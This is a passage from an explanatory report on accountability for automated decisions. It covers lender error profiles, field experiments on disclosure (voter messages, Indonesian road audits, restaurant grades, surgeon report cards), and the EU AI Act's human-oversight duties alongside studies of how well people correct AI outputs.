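| Would default, but approved | 240 of 800 (30%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| All errors | 12% | 28% |

(Cofone and Strandburg call a wrongly refused loan a false negative rather than a false positive, because for them a positive decision is one that benefits the applicant.)

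The lender wrongly refuses good borrowers in group B three times as often as those in group A, although its overall error rate of 15 per cent may look acceptable. Both groups default equally often, so different base rates cannot explain the gap, though they explained part of the conflict between Smart Check's error figures in Amsterdam. The presumption therefore applies, and the lender has to answer it.

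It might answer that lending to the people it refused would lose money. A lender should approve a loan if the chance of default is below

gain from a repaid loan ÷ (gain from a repaid loan + loss from a default)

If a lender gains $500 from each repaid loan and loses $5,000 from each default, it loses money on average when more than about 9 per cent of borrowers default. The lender refused 720 people in group B, of whom 180 (25 per cent) would have defaulted, so refusing them avoided a loss on average.

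The best limit for society may differ from the lender's, because loans also affect borrowers. If a repaid loan is also worth $2,000 to the borrower, the total gain is $2,500 and the limit rises to 33 per cent, so society would want the average refused applicant in group B to get the loan. But Cofone and Strandburg point out that default hurts borrowers too. If it costs the borrower another $5,000, the limit falls to 20 per cent, and refusing is right again. The error profile cannot show which limit is right, but it shows what the lender has to explain. The next stage of disclosure could show whether the lender had tried to pick out the 540 good borrowers among the 720, or had simply let the model treat a short credit history as a sign of risk.

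The first of the proposal's two technical weaknesses is that "lopsided" needs a definition. The errors in group A lean towards approving bad loans when measured by rate (30 per cent against 10), but towards refusing good ones when measured by count (720 against 240). Cofone and Strandburg define the profile by rates but also allow a table of numbers, so a lender could choose whichever looked better.

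The other is that a real lender could not fill in the row of wrongful refusals, because of the selective labels problem. Cofone and Strandburg accept estimates from test data or from closer review of a sample. A random trial would be more reliable but expensive. If this lender approved a tenth of its 2,000 refusals at random, it could expect 74 defaults and 126 repaid loans, for a net loss of about $307,000. Few lenders would spend that unless a rule required it. As a fallback, Cofone and Strandburg would let differences in outcomes between groups support the presumption. The lender approved 84 per cent of group A and 64 per cent of group B, but approval rates, like New York's impact ratios, do not show whether the decisions were right.

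### Gaming and trade secrets

Organisations that resist disclosure often argue that people would game the system. Cofone and Strandburg reply that gaming requires four conditions. The model must measure its target only loosely, and the disclosure must concern something people can change. Changing it must be worth the effort and expense, and the change must improve a person's score without making them more deserving.

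One example is a charity that wants committed staff. If it selects applicants who have volunteered ten hours a week for five years, it can safely publish the rule, because hardly anyone would do that just to get the job. If it asks for a single ten-hour stint, many people will fake commitment, but the rule was already a poor one. Accurate models are therefore usually hard to game. The exceptions are models that rely on a link people can break at will. For example, if police identify gang members by who visits a certain hideout, the gang can meet elsewhere once it finds out.

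The risk of gaming is no reason to withhold an error profile from applicants. An applicant who learns that the lender wrongly refuses 30 per cent of good borrowers in group B can't use that to raise her own score. Gaming is a stronger objection at the later stages, when a lender might have to reveal how much each input counts. Cofone and Strandburg concede that keeping a moderately accurate model secret from the people it scores is sometimes the best available choice. The lender would then give the details to an auditor or regulator, much as de Laat suggested.

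*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) gives the objection theoretical support. In its model, an agent has two tasks, and only he knows which is easier for him. If he knows how the principal will reward each task, he concentrates on the easier one. Uncertainty about which will earn more leads him to spread his effort, but also exposes him to more risk. In some settings, the principal does better by leaving him unsure.

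In Cofone and Strandburg's proposal, the lender is the agent most likely to behave this way. Once a regulator announces which errors and groups it will examine, the lender can improve its results on those and neglect the rest, or pick test data that flatters the model. The regulator could reduce this by publishing the duty to be accurate but withholding the choice of sample and some of the group comparisons until the lender has submitted its model. Cofone and Strandburg ask lenders to disclose how they calculated their rates, which helps, but they worry much more about applicants who game a model than about lenders who game the reported figures.

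The case for trade secrecy is that nobody will invest in a better model if competitors can copy it. Cofone and Strandburg find this argument weakest where a government has built the system or paid a firm to design it, because the public has already covered the cost. In commercial markets, they note, the law normally limits a trade secret by letting rivals take a product apart or invent it independently. A rival can do neither with a credit model if its decisions are scattered among thousands of applicants and only the lender holds the data, so the secret may last much longer than the lender needs to recover its investment. They also argue that secrecy cannot reward good models if buyers cannot tell which models are good.

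They go too far in saying that courts should reject any claim that an error profile helps competitors. If a rival learned that three-quarters of the people refused in group B would have repaid, it would have an excellent reason to look for customers there, and the lender would lose some business it might have won later. The claim is true, but it is a poor reason for secrecy, because good borrowers would get loans and the rival would still have to build its own model to find them. The lender has a better case for keeping the model's code and weights secret, particularly if the model is very accurate, and a court could restrict access to the parties' experts.

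Such restrictions make the public depend on the auditor or agency that sees the details. Cofone and Strandburg recognise that these intermediaries are also agents with their own interests, and that an auditor's independence depends on who pays. But they assume for the sake of argument that disclosure to the public or an oversight body leads to accountability. New York's agency could review published audits, but it found far fewer potential problems than the Comptroller's staff did. A presumption that shifts the burden of proof to the lender is useful only if someone at the regulator reads the lender's answer and is willing to reject it.

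## Field experiments on voters, road builders, restaurants and surgeons

The most rigorous tests of whether information about performance changes behaviour come from outside computing. Two teams assigned the information at random, one to voters in several countries and the other to villages in Indonesia, so any other differences between the groups they compared should be due to chance. Most research on restaurants and surgeons compares places that adopted a disclosure policy with places that did not, which is weaker evidence.

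### Telling voters how politicians performed

Voters can remove politicians from office but often know little about what those politicians have done, so charities and donors pay for campaigns to inform voters. Earlier studies of these campaigns had conflicting results, and studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) reports a set of trials, called Metaketa I, that was designed to avoid this problem. Seven teams agreed on common measures, registered a plan for their joint analysis before the trials began, and promised to publish whatever they found. Six trials went ahead, two in Uganda and one each in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso and Mexico. A seventh, in India, failed for practical reasons.

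In the two months before an election, the teams sent randomly chosen voters a flyer, text message or video about the politician or party in office. Voters in Benin learned how active their representative was in parliamentary sessions, and voters in Brazil learned whether auditors had rejected the mayor's accounts. Each message compared the politician with others.

News can change voters' minds only if it differs from what they expected, so in five of the trials the teams asked voters beforehand how they rated the politician. The news counted as good if the rating in the message was higher than the voter's own, or if it confirmed a favourable opinion, and otherwise it counted as bad. The correlation between the two ratings was only 0.05, so most voters had a lot to learn from the messages.

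Across 24,007 observations, good news raised support for the incumbent by 0.62 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.95 to 3.19). Bad news also raised it, by 0.36 points (−2.80 to 3.51), although it was expected to lower it. Neither figure differs reliably from zero. When the researchers repeated the analysis with 18,886 combinations of methods, fewer than 1 per cent gave a significant effect on votes. However, the trials could reliably detect only a change of about five percentage points. A large average effect is therefore unlikely, but the trials do not rule out an effect of two or three points, which could decide a close election.

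Dunning and colleagues think the messages had no effect mainly because they did not change what voters thought of the politicians' honesty or effort. In some trials, voters also had trouble understanding the message. The researchers found no sign that trust in the source, or ethnic or party ties to the candidate, explained the result. Some politicians tried to undermine bad news, but the messages also had no effect where nobody did.

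Three teams also presented the information in public, so that voters would know their neighbours had seen it. Good news then had a large effect, though most of it came from one trial. Bad news still had no effect, which gives little support to the hope that publicity will remove bad politicians.

### Auditing village roads

In 2003 and 2004 Benjamin Olken ran an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with government money (Olken 2007, *Monitoring Corruption*). A typical grant was about $8,800, more than a village's usual annual budget. A local team bought the materials, hired workers and accounted for the money at village meetings. Before construction began, Olken's staff told a random selection of villages that the government audit agency would certainly audit their project and read its findings aloud to the village. The other villages had the usual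 4 per cent chance of an audit.

Olken did not rely on the auditors or the village accounts to measure corruption. His engineers dug samples from each finished road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. The engineers also built four short test roads to learn how much material normally goes missing during construction. He then calculated

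missing spending = ln(reported cost) − ln(estimated actual cost)

which is roughly the share of the money that nobody could account for. It averaged 24 per cent.

For roads and related works such as culverts, about 29 per cent of spending was missing in villages without the audit warning and 20 per cent in villages with it. The true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from less than one percentage point to more than 17. For the roads alone, the estimate ranges from 4.8 to 8.5 points depending on the method. Olken settles on about eight points.

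The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than the audit itself. The engineers took their measurements before the final audits, and villages that were also audited during construction did no better than the others.

Nearly a fifth of the money still went missing in villages that knew an audit was coming. The auditors found problems in 90 per cent of villages, but these were mostly procedural, such as missing receipts or purchases without written tenders, and did not prove theft. Prosecutions were rare, so officials mainly risked public embarrassment and losing the next election. Olken estimates that audits cut missing spending to about 6 per cent where the village head faced re-election within two years. Officials in audited villages also gave more project jobs to their relatives, which the auditors did not check. Olken thinks this may have replaced some of the theft, though relatives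 may also have been more reliable workers.

He also tested whether villagers could do the monitoring themselves. In Java it is rude to attend a meeting without an invitation, so village heads could keep others away by inviting only their supporters. Olken's staff sent 300 or 500 invitations in some villages, and in others sent the invitations with an anonymous comment form. Attendance rose by about 40 per cent, and the forms brought in hundreds of comments per village, but missing spending hardly changed on average.

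The invitations did reduce missing wages but not missing materials, and materials made up about three-quarters of the cost. Workers who complain about unpaid wages may get the money themselves, while the benefit of counting truckloads of gravel goes to everyone else. The comment forms reduced missing spending only when schools distributed them, because village officials could otherwise steer the forms to their supporters.

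### Restaurant grades and a salmonella outbreak

Los Angeles County had inspected restaurants for years before January 1998, when it began giving each one a card with an A, B or C for hygiene. Most cities in the county soon required restaurants to display the card in the window. Jin and Leslie found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) that mandatory display raised inspection scores by about 5 per cent. Earlier inspection scores had not affected revenue, but customers responded to the displayed grades. Revenue rose by 5.7 per cent at restaurants that had to display an A and by 0.7 per cent at those with a B, and fell by 1 per cent at those with a C.

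Inspectors might have become more generous, so Jin and Leslie also examined hospital admissions for foodborne illness and found that the grades had reduced these admissions by 20 per cent. This became one of the best-known results in research on disclosure. Fung, Graham and Weil, who proposed the action cycle, treated the Los Angeles grades as a model policy. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that people had cited the result in 61 per cent of the policy debates they identified about adopting grades.

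Jin and Leslie used data from 1995 to 1999. Ho and his co-authors collected longer records and found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had struck the south of the state just before that period. Contaminated eggs from a single ranch seem to have been the main cause. Illness was already falling across the region when Los Angeles introduced the grades. In 1998 reported salmonella cases fell by 20 per cent in Los Angeles and by 41 per cent in Orange County, which had no grades. When the researchers applied the original model to the rest of Southern California, where no county had changed its grading policy, they found the same apparent effect.

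The model had a second fault. Jin and Leslie compared foodborne illness with other digestive illness, such as ulcers, to allow for general changes in hospital admissions. The full comparison is

effect = (foodborne change in LA − foodborne change elsewhere) − (digestive change in LA − digestive change elsewhere)

but their model assumed that both kinds of illness followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. In the rest of Southern California, foodborne admissions fell by 0.19 on a logarithmic scale and other digestive admissions rose by 0.09. The model used the average, a fall of 0.05, for both:

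one trend elsewhere: (−0.20 + 0.05) − (0.09 + 0.05) = −0.29

separate trends: (−0.19 + 0.19) − (0.08 − 0.09) = 0.01

The first result would be a fall of about a quarter, and the second is practically zero. (The paper gives −0.28 and 0.02 because it rounds later.) Omitting the trend matters less when the comparison is with all of California, as in the original study, but including it still makes the estimated effect considerably smaller.

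In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions had fallen in Los Angeles compared with the rest of California. They accepted that the fall did not differ significantly from that in the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) answered in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* that such an effect should have appeared first and most strongly in Los Angeles. The fall was equally large throughout a region of 55,000 square miles within the first few months, which makes the outbreak the more convincing explanation.

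The grades may still have affected health, because according to Ho and colleagues, the corrected methods would miss even a substantial effect. Their reanalysis also did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores, so customers may well have responded to the grades.

A later trial avoided most of these problems. The health department for Seattle and King County wanted grades everywhere in 2017, so Handan-Nader, Ho and Elias (2020) randomly chose the order in which four areas received them. *Feasible Policy Evaluation by Design* reports no appreciable effect on illness, hospital admissions or food handling. Separate inspectors, who gave no grades, checked the food handling. The regular inspectors may have become less likely to record serious violations when conditions had not changed, as Jin and Leslie had worried. The public may also have reported more suspected food poisoning,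 perhaps because the grades made people more alert.

### Surgeons and risk adjustment

In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began to publish report cards with death rates for heart bypass operations. *Is more information better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) found that hospitals then performed fewer bypasses on severely ill patients and gave them less effective treatments that the report cards did not cover. NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients* recounts that sceptics had warned of this, because turning away difficult patients improves a hospital's ranking.

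Risk adjustment is supposed to remove that incentive. A statistical model predicts each patient's chance of dying from facts such as age and other illnesses. Adding up these chances gives the number of deaths to expect from an average surgeon with the same patients. A common formula is

risk-adjusted death rate = (actual deaths ÷ expected deaths) × average death rate

Suppose the average death rate is 3 per cent. One surgeon operates on 150 patients with a 2 per cent risk of death and 50 with a 10 per cent risk, so the model predicts eight deaths, and eight patients die. Another operates on 200 patients with a 2 per cent risk. The model predicts four deaths, and five patients die. The first surgeon's raw death rate is 4 per cent and the second's is 2.5 per cent, but after adjustment for risk the first surgeon's rate is 3 per cent and the second's is 3.75 per cent.

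The adjustment fails when the surgeon can see a risk factor that the model does not include. Suppose that ten of the first surgeon's 50 high-risk patients are unusually frail and have a 30 per cent risk, while the other 40 have a 5 per cent risk. The average is still 10 per cent, so the model's estimate is right for the group. If she refuses the ten frail patients, the model predicts seven deaths among her remaining patients but only about five will occur, so her adjusted rate falls from 3 per cent to 2.1 even though her surgery is no better. If half of the ten would die without the operation, about two more of them will die than if she had operated. The report card omits those deaths because it counts only patients who had surgery.

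Chance adds to the pressure on surgeons to refuse difficult cases. A surgeon with eight expected deaths will have 12 or more about one year in ten, even if her work is exactly average, and her published rate will then be at least 4.5 per cent. A surgeon who doubts that the model adjusts enough for difficult cases may refuse them even when it does.

To find these hidden harms, Dranove and colleagues used national data on all elderly patients at risk of heart surgery, not just those who had it. The report cards clearly improved the matching of patients with hospitals, but overall, treatment used more resources and health outcomes were worse, particularly for sicker patients. The researchers conclude that the cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. Unlike Olken, they could not assign the policy at random, so other changes in the two states may have contributed to these results.

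### What separated the results

| Information | Who could act on it, and how | How agents could look better without improving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages to voters | Each voter, with one vote among thousands | Undermine the message | No detectable average change in votes |
| Certain audits of roads | Auditors and villagers, through embarrassment, elections and occasionally the courts | Tidy the paperwork, or favour relatives in ways nobody checked | Missing spending fell by about eight points |
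| Invitations and comment forms | Villagers, by questioning officials at meetings | Steer the forms to supporters | No significant average change in missing spending |
| Restaurant grades | Customers, by eating elsewhere | Benefit from lenient inspectors | Revenue responded, but there is no reliable evidence of less illness |
| Surgical report cards | Patients and their doctors, by choosing another hospital | Refuse the sickest patients | Better matching, but worse health overall |

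Agents seem to respond when someone can penalize them for a bad result. Restaurants and hospitals could lose customers, and village officials faced audits whose results their neighbours would hear. Whether the response does any good depends on how easily agents can improve their score without improving their work. Village officials could tidy their receipts, but they knew the auditors would also inspect the road, which may be why they put more material into it. Five such different cases cannot prove this pattern, though the contrast between audits and invitations comes from within one experiment.

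In the studies of roads, restaurants and surgery, researchers measured something other than the score to find out whether the service had improved. If Olken had used the village accounts, he would have found no missing money, because the accounts had to cover every rupiah.

### Lessons for automated decisions

An organisation that uses software can select its cases much as surgeons did. Suppose a city's model handles 1,000 welfare applications and is wrong about 5 per cent of the 900 simple ones and 40 per cent of the 100 difficult ones, for an overall error rate of 8.5 per cent. If the city sends the difficult applications to caseworkers and reports only on the model, the published rate falls to 5 per cent, even if the caseworkers do no better. That may be a sensible way to divide the work, but a forum can judge it only if the city reports results for all applicants.

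Comparing organisations raises the same problem, because a lender with simple cases will make fewer errors than one with difficult cases. Models are easier to compare than surgeons because an auditor can run the same applications through two models, which removes the need for risk adjustment. The auditor still needs to know the right answers, and lenders often don't know whether the people they refused would have repaid. The test also doesn't measure how staff act on the output.

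Olken's results on wages and materials fit the Robodebt scheme well, since recipients won appeals against their own debts without stopping the averaging. Complaints are likely to reveal errors that cost one person a noticeable sum, but finding faults that cost many people a little, or that they cannot see, takes an auditor whose job is to look for them.

Warning of an audit can also be effective in organisations that use software, because the manager who sets a model's cut-off may check it more carefully if she knows an auditor is coming. She will have less reason to do this if the auditors look only at documents, as the many procedural findings in Indonesia suggest.

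The voter trials are a poor guide to what managers or boards will do. A voter has to judge a politician's whole record with a single vote that almost never decides the result, whereas a lending manager can change one setting and see what happens. The trials still show that people can receive relevant information and keep the opinion they already had, so documentation that a board received a report is weak evidence that the report affected its judgment.

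Models tend to improve over time, so error rates may fall after a disclosure law for reasons unrelated to it, just as salmonella was already declining in Los Angeles when the restaurant grades appeared. A regulator could use King County's method to learn whether disclosure had improved the decisions. Governments often introduce new duties in stages, so the regulator could choose at random which of several similar organisations must start first, then compare their error rates with those of the organisations still waiting.

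## Europe's rule on informed human oversight, and the experiments that test it

A human overseer sees a system's output before it takes effect and can correct it directly, whereas the voters, villagers and patients who received information about performance could change a decision only by putting pressure on somebody else. The European Union's 2024 AI Act relies on such overseers for the systems it classes as high-risk, including software for recruitment, education and essential public services. It requires the organisations that supply and use these systems to keep overseers informed, assuming that an informed person will notice when the software is wrong. Researchers have tested that assumption many times, with mostly disappointing results.

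### What the AI Act requires

The European Commission's online text of *Article 13* requires the provider, which supplies the system, to give the deployer instructions that state the system's purpose, its accuracy in tests, and any known circumstances that could make it less accurate or endanger people's health, safety or rights. The instructions must also cover performance for particular groups "when appropriate", and help the deployer interpret the output "where applicable". These qualifications leave the provider some room to decide that a deployer doesn't need to know how the system performs for particular groups.

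*Article 14* of the same text requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, detect malfunctions and stop the system. She must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular case. The provider must enable her to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output.

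Under Article 26, the deployer must choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and support them. (Guidance for banks has a similar requirement for people who review models, called "effective challenge".) The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when it has used the system in a decision about them. If the deployer has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or rights, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

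Together, the three articles give the overseer process information, test results and a record of what the system did. None expressly requires the deployer to find out how its own decisions turned out and tell the overseer, although a regulator could interpret the duty to monitor as requiring this.

The duty on automation bias is odd because it requires providers to influence how another organisation's employees think. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the law's focus on providers neglects two causes of the bias, the design of the system and the setting where people use it. For example, a recruiter who is fully aware of automation bias may still have no time to resist it if they have 400 files to read by Friday.

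These duties do not yet apply. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That was six days before the duties would have begun for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment. The duties will now apply to those uses from 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). They will apply to Annex I systems, mainly software in products already covered by EU safety law, from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

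### A recruiter who can see the scores but not change them

One municipality preparing for the Act allowed an outside auditor to examine a recruitment tool before adopting it. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment*, describe the assessment. The same researchers' *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) works out which questions each person involved could answer. (Brännström co-owns the auditing firm, which earned a fee for the assessment but not for the research.)

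The candidate answers questions in a chat that feels like a conversation, but the chat program only records the answers. Other software then scores each answer without using the rest of the interview. The weighted total determines the candidate's rank. For a minority of candidates, outsourced human assessors do the scoring instead, and they read the whole interview.

The recruiter can open any file and see each question, answer and score, but not whether a model or a person gave the scores. Suppose a candidate appeals. Two of her early answers were hostile and scored zero, and her next 16 were competent but also scored low. A person who had read everything might have marked down the later answers because of the earlier hostility, but software that scores each answer alone should not have. Brännström and colleagues point out that whoever hears the appeal can see that something is wrong but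 cannot find out what.

The candidate knows what she said and sees her total score, but not the score for each answer. The researchers interviewed two municipal employees who had used the tool as candidates elsewhere. They knew that AI would evaluate them, but not that the program they were chatting with played no part in the evaluation. A candidate who thinks the chat program evaluates her might answer a question by referring to something she said earlier, which the scoring software will not see. Candidates also did not know that a person might score them.

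Publishing documents about a system does not necessarily close this gap. Canada's government publishes an impact assessment of the software that sorts visa applications by risk, but Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, found that applicants on Reddit were still trying to use one another's experiences to work out how officials reach decisions.

The recruiter has far more information than the candidate, but the tool gives her no way to edit a score or the ranking. She can still disregard the output, in the terms of Article 14, by choosing somebody else. To do so she has to read the answers and keep her own notes, whereas accepting the ranking takes no effort. If 400 people apply and each file takes ten minutes, checking them all would take about 67 hours. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) sets a stricter standard for diagnostic software, which must let a physician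 change a diagnosis she disputes and must then use the changed version.

The recruiter's control also depends on where in the hiring process the municipality uses the tool. Brännström and colleagues compare three options. In the first, the tool only checks basic requirements, and staff assess everyone who meets them. In the second, the tool's ranking replaces the scores that the recruiter and the hiring manager used to give independently before a selection meeting. They now arrive without opinions of their own, so the discussion is likely to start from the ranking. In the third, staff see only the highest-ranked candidates, so the recruiter cannot correct mistakes about the others. The software is identical in all three, so a provider could supply the same instructions for each.

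Staff had been keeping poor records of their meetings, so the personnel manager could not reconstruct how they had reached a decision. With the tool's scores, the manager could have done so in part. After the assessment, the municipality began to log informal decisions, and the provider had to disclose which candidates human assessors had scored. But the researchers analysed planned uses and did not measure what recruiters did, so their papers show where automation bias could arise but not how often it does.

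### Whether people improve on the machine

Measuring this requires experiments in which people do a task with and without software. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In nearly all of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. To compare different tasks, they converted each result into a standard measure, which apart from a correction for small samples is

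*g* = (average score of people with AI − average score of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation

People with AI did better than people without it (*g* = 0.64), so the average person with AI outperformed roughly 74 per cent of those without. But people with AI did worse than whichever performed better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

Much depended on who was better to begin with. If people were better at the task than the AI, the combination did better than either (*g* = 0.46). If the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse (*g* = −0.54). A study that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss found both patterns with the same experimental design:

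| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. In the hotel task, people presumably overruled the AI at the wrong moments.

A little algebra shows how demanding the overseer's job is. Let *a* be the share of cases that the system gets right, *c* the share of its errors that she corrects, and *s* the share of its right answers that she wrongly overrules. She improves on the system's accuracy only if

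*c* ÷ *s* > *a* ÷ (1 − *a*)

*c* has to be at least 2.7 times *s* for a system that is right 73 per cent of the time, and at least 19 times *s* for one that is right 95 per cent of the time. Suppose such a system decides 1,000 cases and makes 50 errors. An overseer who corrects half of the errors, but wrongly overrules 3 per cent of the right answers, removes 25 errors and adds about 28.

The stated aim of Article 14 is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so accuracy is not the only reason for having an overseer. An overseer who lowers a system's accuracy can still reduce harm, for example if each error she corrects would have done ten times as much harm as each one she introduces. The pooled experiments measured average performance, so they cannot show how often people prevent rare, serious mistakes.

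Most of those experiments tested systems from before generative AI, the kind of model that writes text or makes images. So Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, built a set of AI agents that finds new experiments and adds them to a running analysis. By 26 October 2026 it covered 420 papers, all on generative AI and almost none of them in the earlier analysis. As in the earlier analysis, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments also tested the AI alone.

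The gap has therefore not closed as models have become more capable, but the two confidence intervals overlap, so it is hard to say whether it has grown. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take months to appear, so many of the experiments probably used models that developers have since replaced. If newer models outperform people on more tasks, the inequality above suggests that overseers will find it even harder to improve on the models' accuracy. The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

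The results also varied greatly between experiments. Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This is a correlation across studies, but it suggests that a recruiter may add more by calling a candidate's former employer than by rescoring answers the AI has already scored.

### Apartment prices and a visible formula

One reason for requiring information is that a person who understands how a system works should be able to tell when it goes wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants used a simple model to help them estimate the selling prices of apartments in New York. Some could see its formula, including how much it added for each bathroom, while others saw only its prediction. The model used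 either two or eight facts about each apartment. Everybody saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people priced ten practice apartments, learning the actual price after each one, and then priced 12 more. Those who saw the formula of a model that used two facts about each apartment were better at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw a model that used eight facts, without its formula. Following the model more closely would have improved their estimates, because the model alone was more accurate than people using it.

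The last apartment, which was invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not account for there being only one bedroom, so its price was far too high. People who could see the formula stayed closer to that price than people who could not. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result.

The researchers suspected that the formula had distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the first two experiments. The third experiment also changed the practice round, so the early estimates may not be the only cause of the improvement. In the fourth, some participants saw a note saying that an apartment was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the formula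 almost disappeared.

The participants were not professionals, received a small flat fee, and did not have to justify their estimates to anyone, so the experiment may exaggerate how easily a trained overseer would miss such an error. The model's entire formula also fit on a screen, and few high-risk systems are that simple. But a deployer could easily adopt the remedies that seemed to work. For example, a recruiter could score a sample of interviews herself before seeing the tool's scores.

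### Child welfare screeners and a faulty score

The best counter-evidence comes from real decisions in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where screeners answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20, based on government records about the family. The tool marked a case for mandatory investigation if the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home was high enough, and a screener then needed a supervisor's approval to close the case.

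The county later discovered that a fault had made some of the scores wrong, for instance by entering zeros where the records showed earlier events. Because the county disclosed the fault, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, could recalculate the scores and see what the screeners had done. Their data included 11,802 cases in which the screeners had a choice.

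The screeners paid attention to the tool, investigating more high-scoring cases and fewer low-scoring ones than before, but they did not follow it blindly. They investigated 66 per cent of all the cases marked as mandatory, but 57 per cent of those that the correct score would not have marked as mandatory. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher and about 30 per cent of the others. Of the families investigated in that range, more than half of those whose displayed score was too low then received services, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

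The screeners were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Inflated scores below the top of the scale made little difference to how they treated a case, but they investigated more than half of the cases wrongly marked for mandatory investigation. Some of those investigations may have been justified, because even a correctly calculated score is only a prediction.

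De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the screeners did so well, but could not test them. The screeners heard the call, which was not an input to the tool. They could also look up the records, so they could see a family's history even if the software had entered a zero. And they had made these decisions for years without a score. New staff who have always worked with a score may be worse at spotting errors, so a county could gradually lose this safeguard as experienced screeners leave.

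The tool did not explain its scores. The researchers think that showing the inputs might have exposed the fault sooner, but might also have persuaded screeners that they did not need to check the records. The apartment experiments give some support to the second possibility, since people there corrected the model better when something made them look at the apartment itself.

Accountability may matter too. De-Arteaga and colleagues review earlier research which found that people show less automation bias when they are accountable to others. The screeners were deciding about real children and could expect questions if they closed a case and a child came to harm.

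### Explanations, accuracy figures and feedback

Deployers can give an overseer three kinds of help. Article 13 of the Act always requires accuracy figures, but it requires explanations only where applicable. Whether the overseer also gets feedback on past results depends on how the deployer interprets its duty to monitor.

The evidence on explanations is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that explanations made no significant difference. In 2026 they found that AI help improved people's performance over working unaided by more in experiments where the AI gave explanations, though those experiments may have differed in other ways. Both findings concern performance on the whole task. An explanation may help a doctor reach the right diagnosis but not help her notice when the AI is wrong. In the apartment experiments, which tested large errors directly, seeing the formula made people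 worse at correcting them.

An accuracy figure can be a confidence level for each case or a rate for the whole system. Confidence levels also made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. Research reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues indicates that people rely more on a system if they hear that it is accurate. A high overall rate therefore helps people who trust a good system too little, but they can't use it to identify which outputs to doubt.

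Error rates for each type of case are more useful than an overall rate. In the earlier example, a city's model gets 5 per cent of 900 simple welfare applications wrong and 40 per cent of 100 difficult ones. A caseworker who has time to check 100 applications and knows only the overall error rate of 8.5 per cent may pick them at random, and will then find eight or nine errors on average. If she knows the two separate rates, she can check the difficult applications and find 40. This is a calculation rather than an experimental result, but it fits the fourth apartment experiment, in which telling people where to look restored their ability to correct the model.

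Feedback changes how much people rely on a system. According to research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, people who repeatedly see software make the same mistake rely on it less. Some prefer human judgment even when they have clear evidence that the software is more accurate, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues put the strange apartments last in their first experiment for this reason.

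An overseer who hears only about failures is therefore likely to overrule the system too often. She needs results for a fair sample of cases, including those in which she overruled the system. If she learned that 30 of her last 50 corrections had been mistakes, she could reasonably become more cautious about overruling it. The municipality would have no results for rejected candidates (the selective labels problem), so it would have to ask experienced recruiters to reassess a sample of them without seeing the system's scores.

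None of these studies compared the three kinds of help directly, and none of the three has reliably made people better at catching a machine's errors. If a deployer could offer only one, error rates for each type of case would be the best choice, because the overseer can use them to decide where to spend her time. There is a good argument for feedback but little direct evidence. Explanations are the weakest choice for catching errors, although they may have other uses, such as helping a rejected candidate to appeal.

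### The objection that oversight rules do harm

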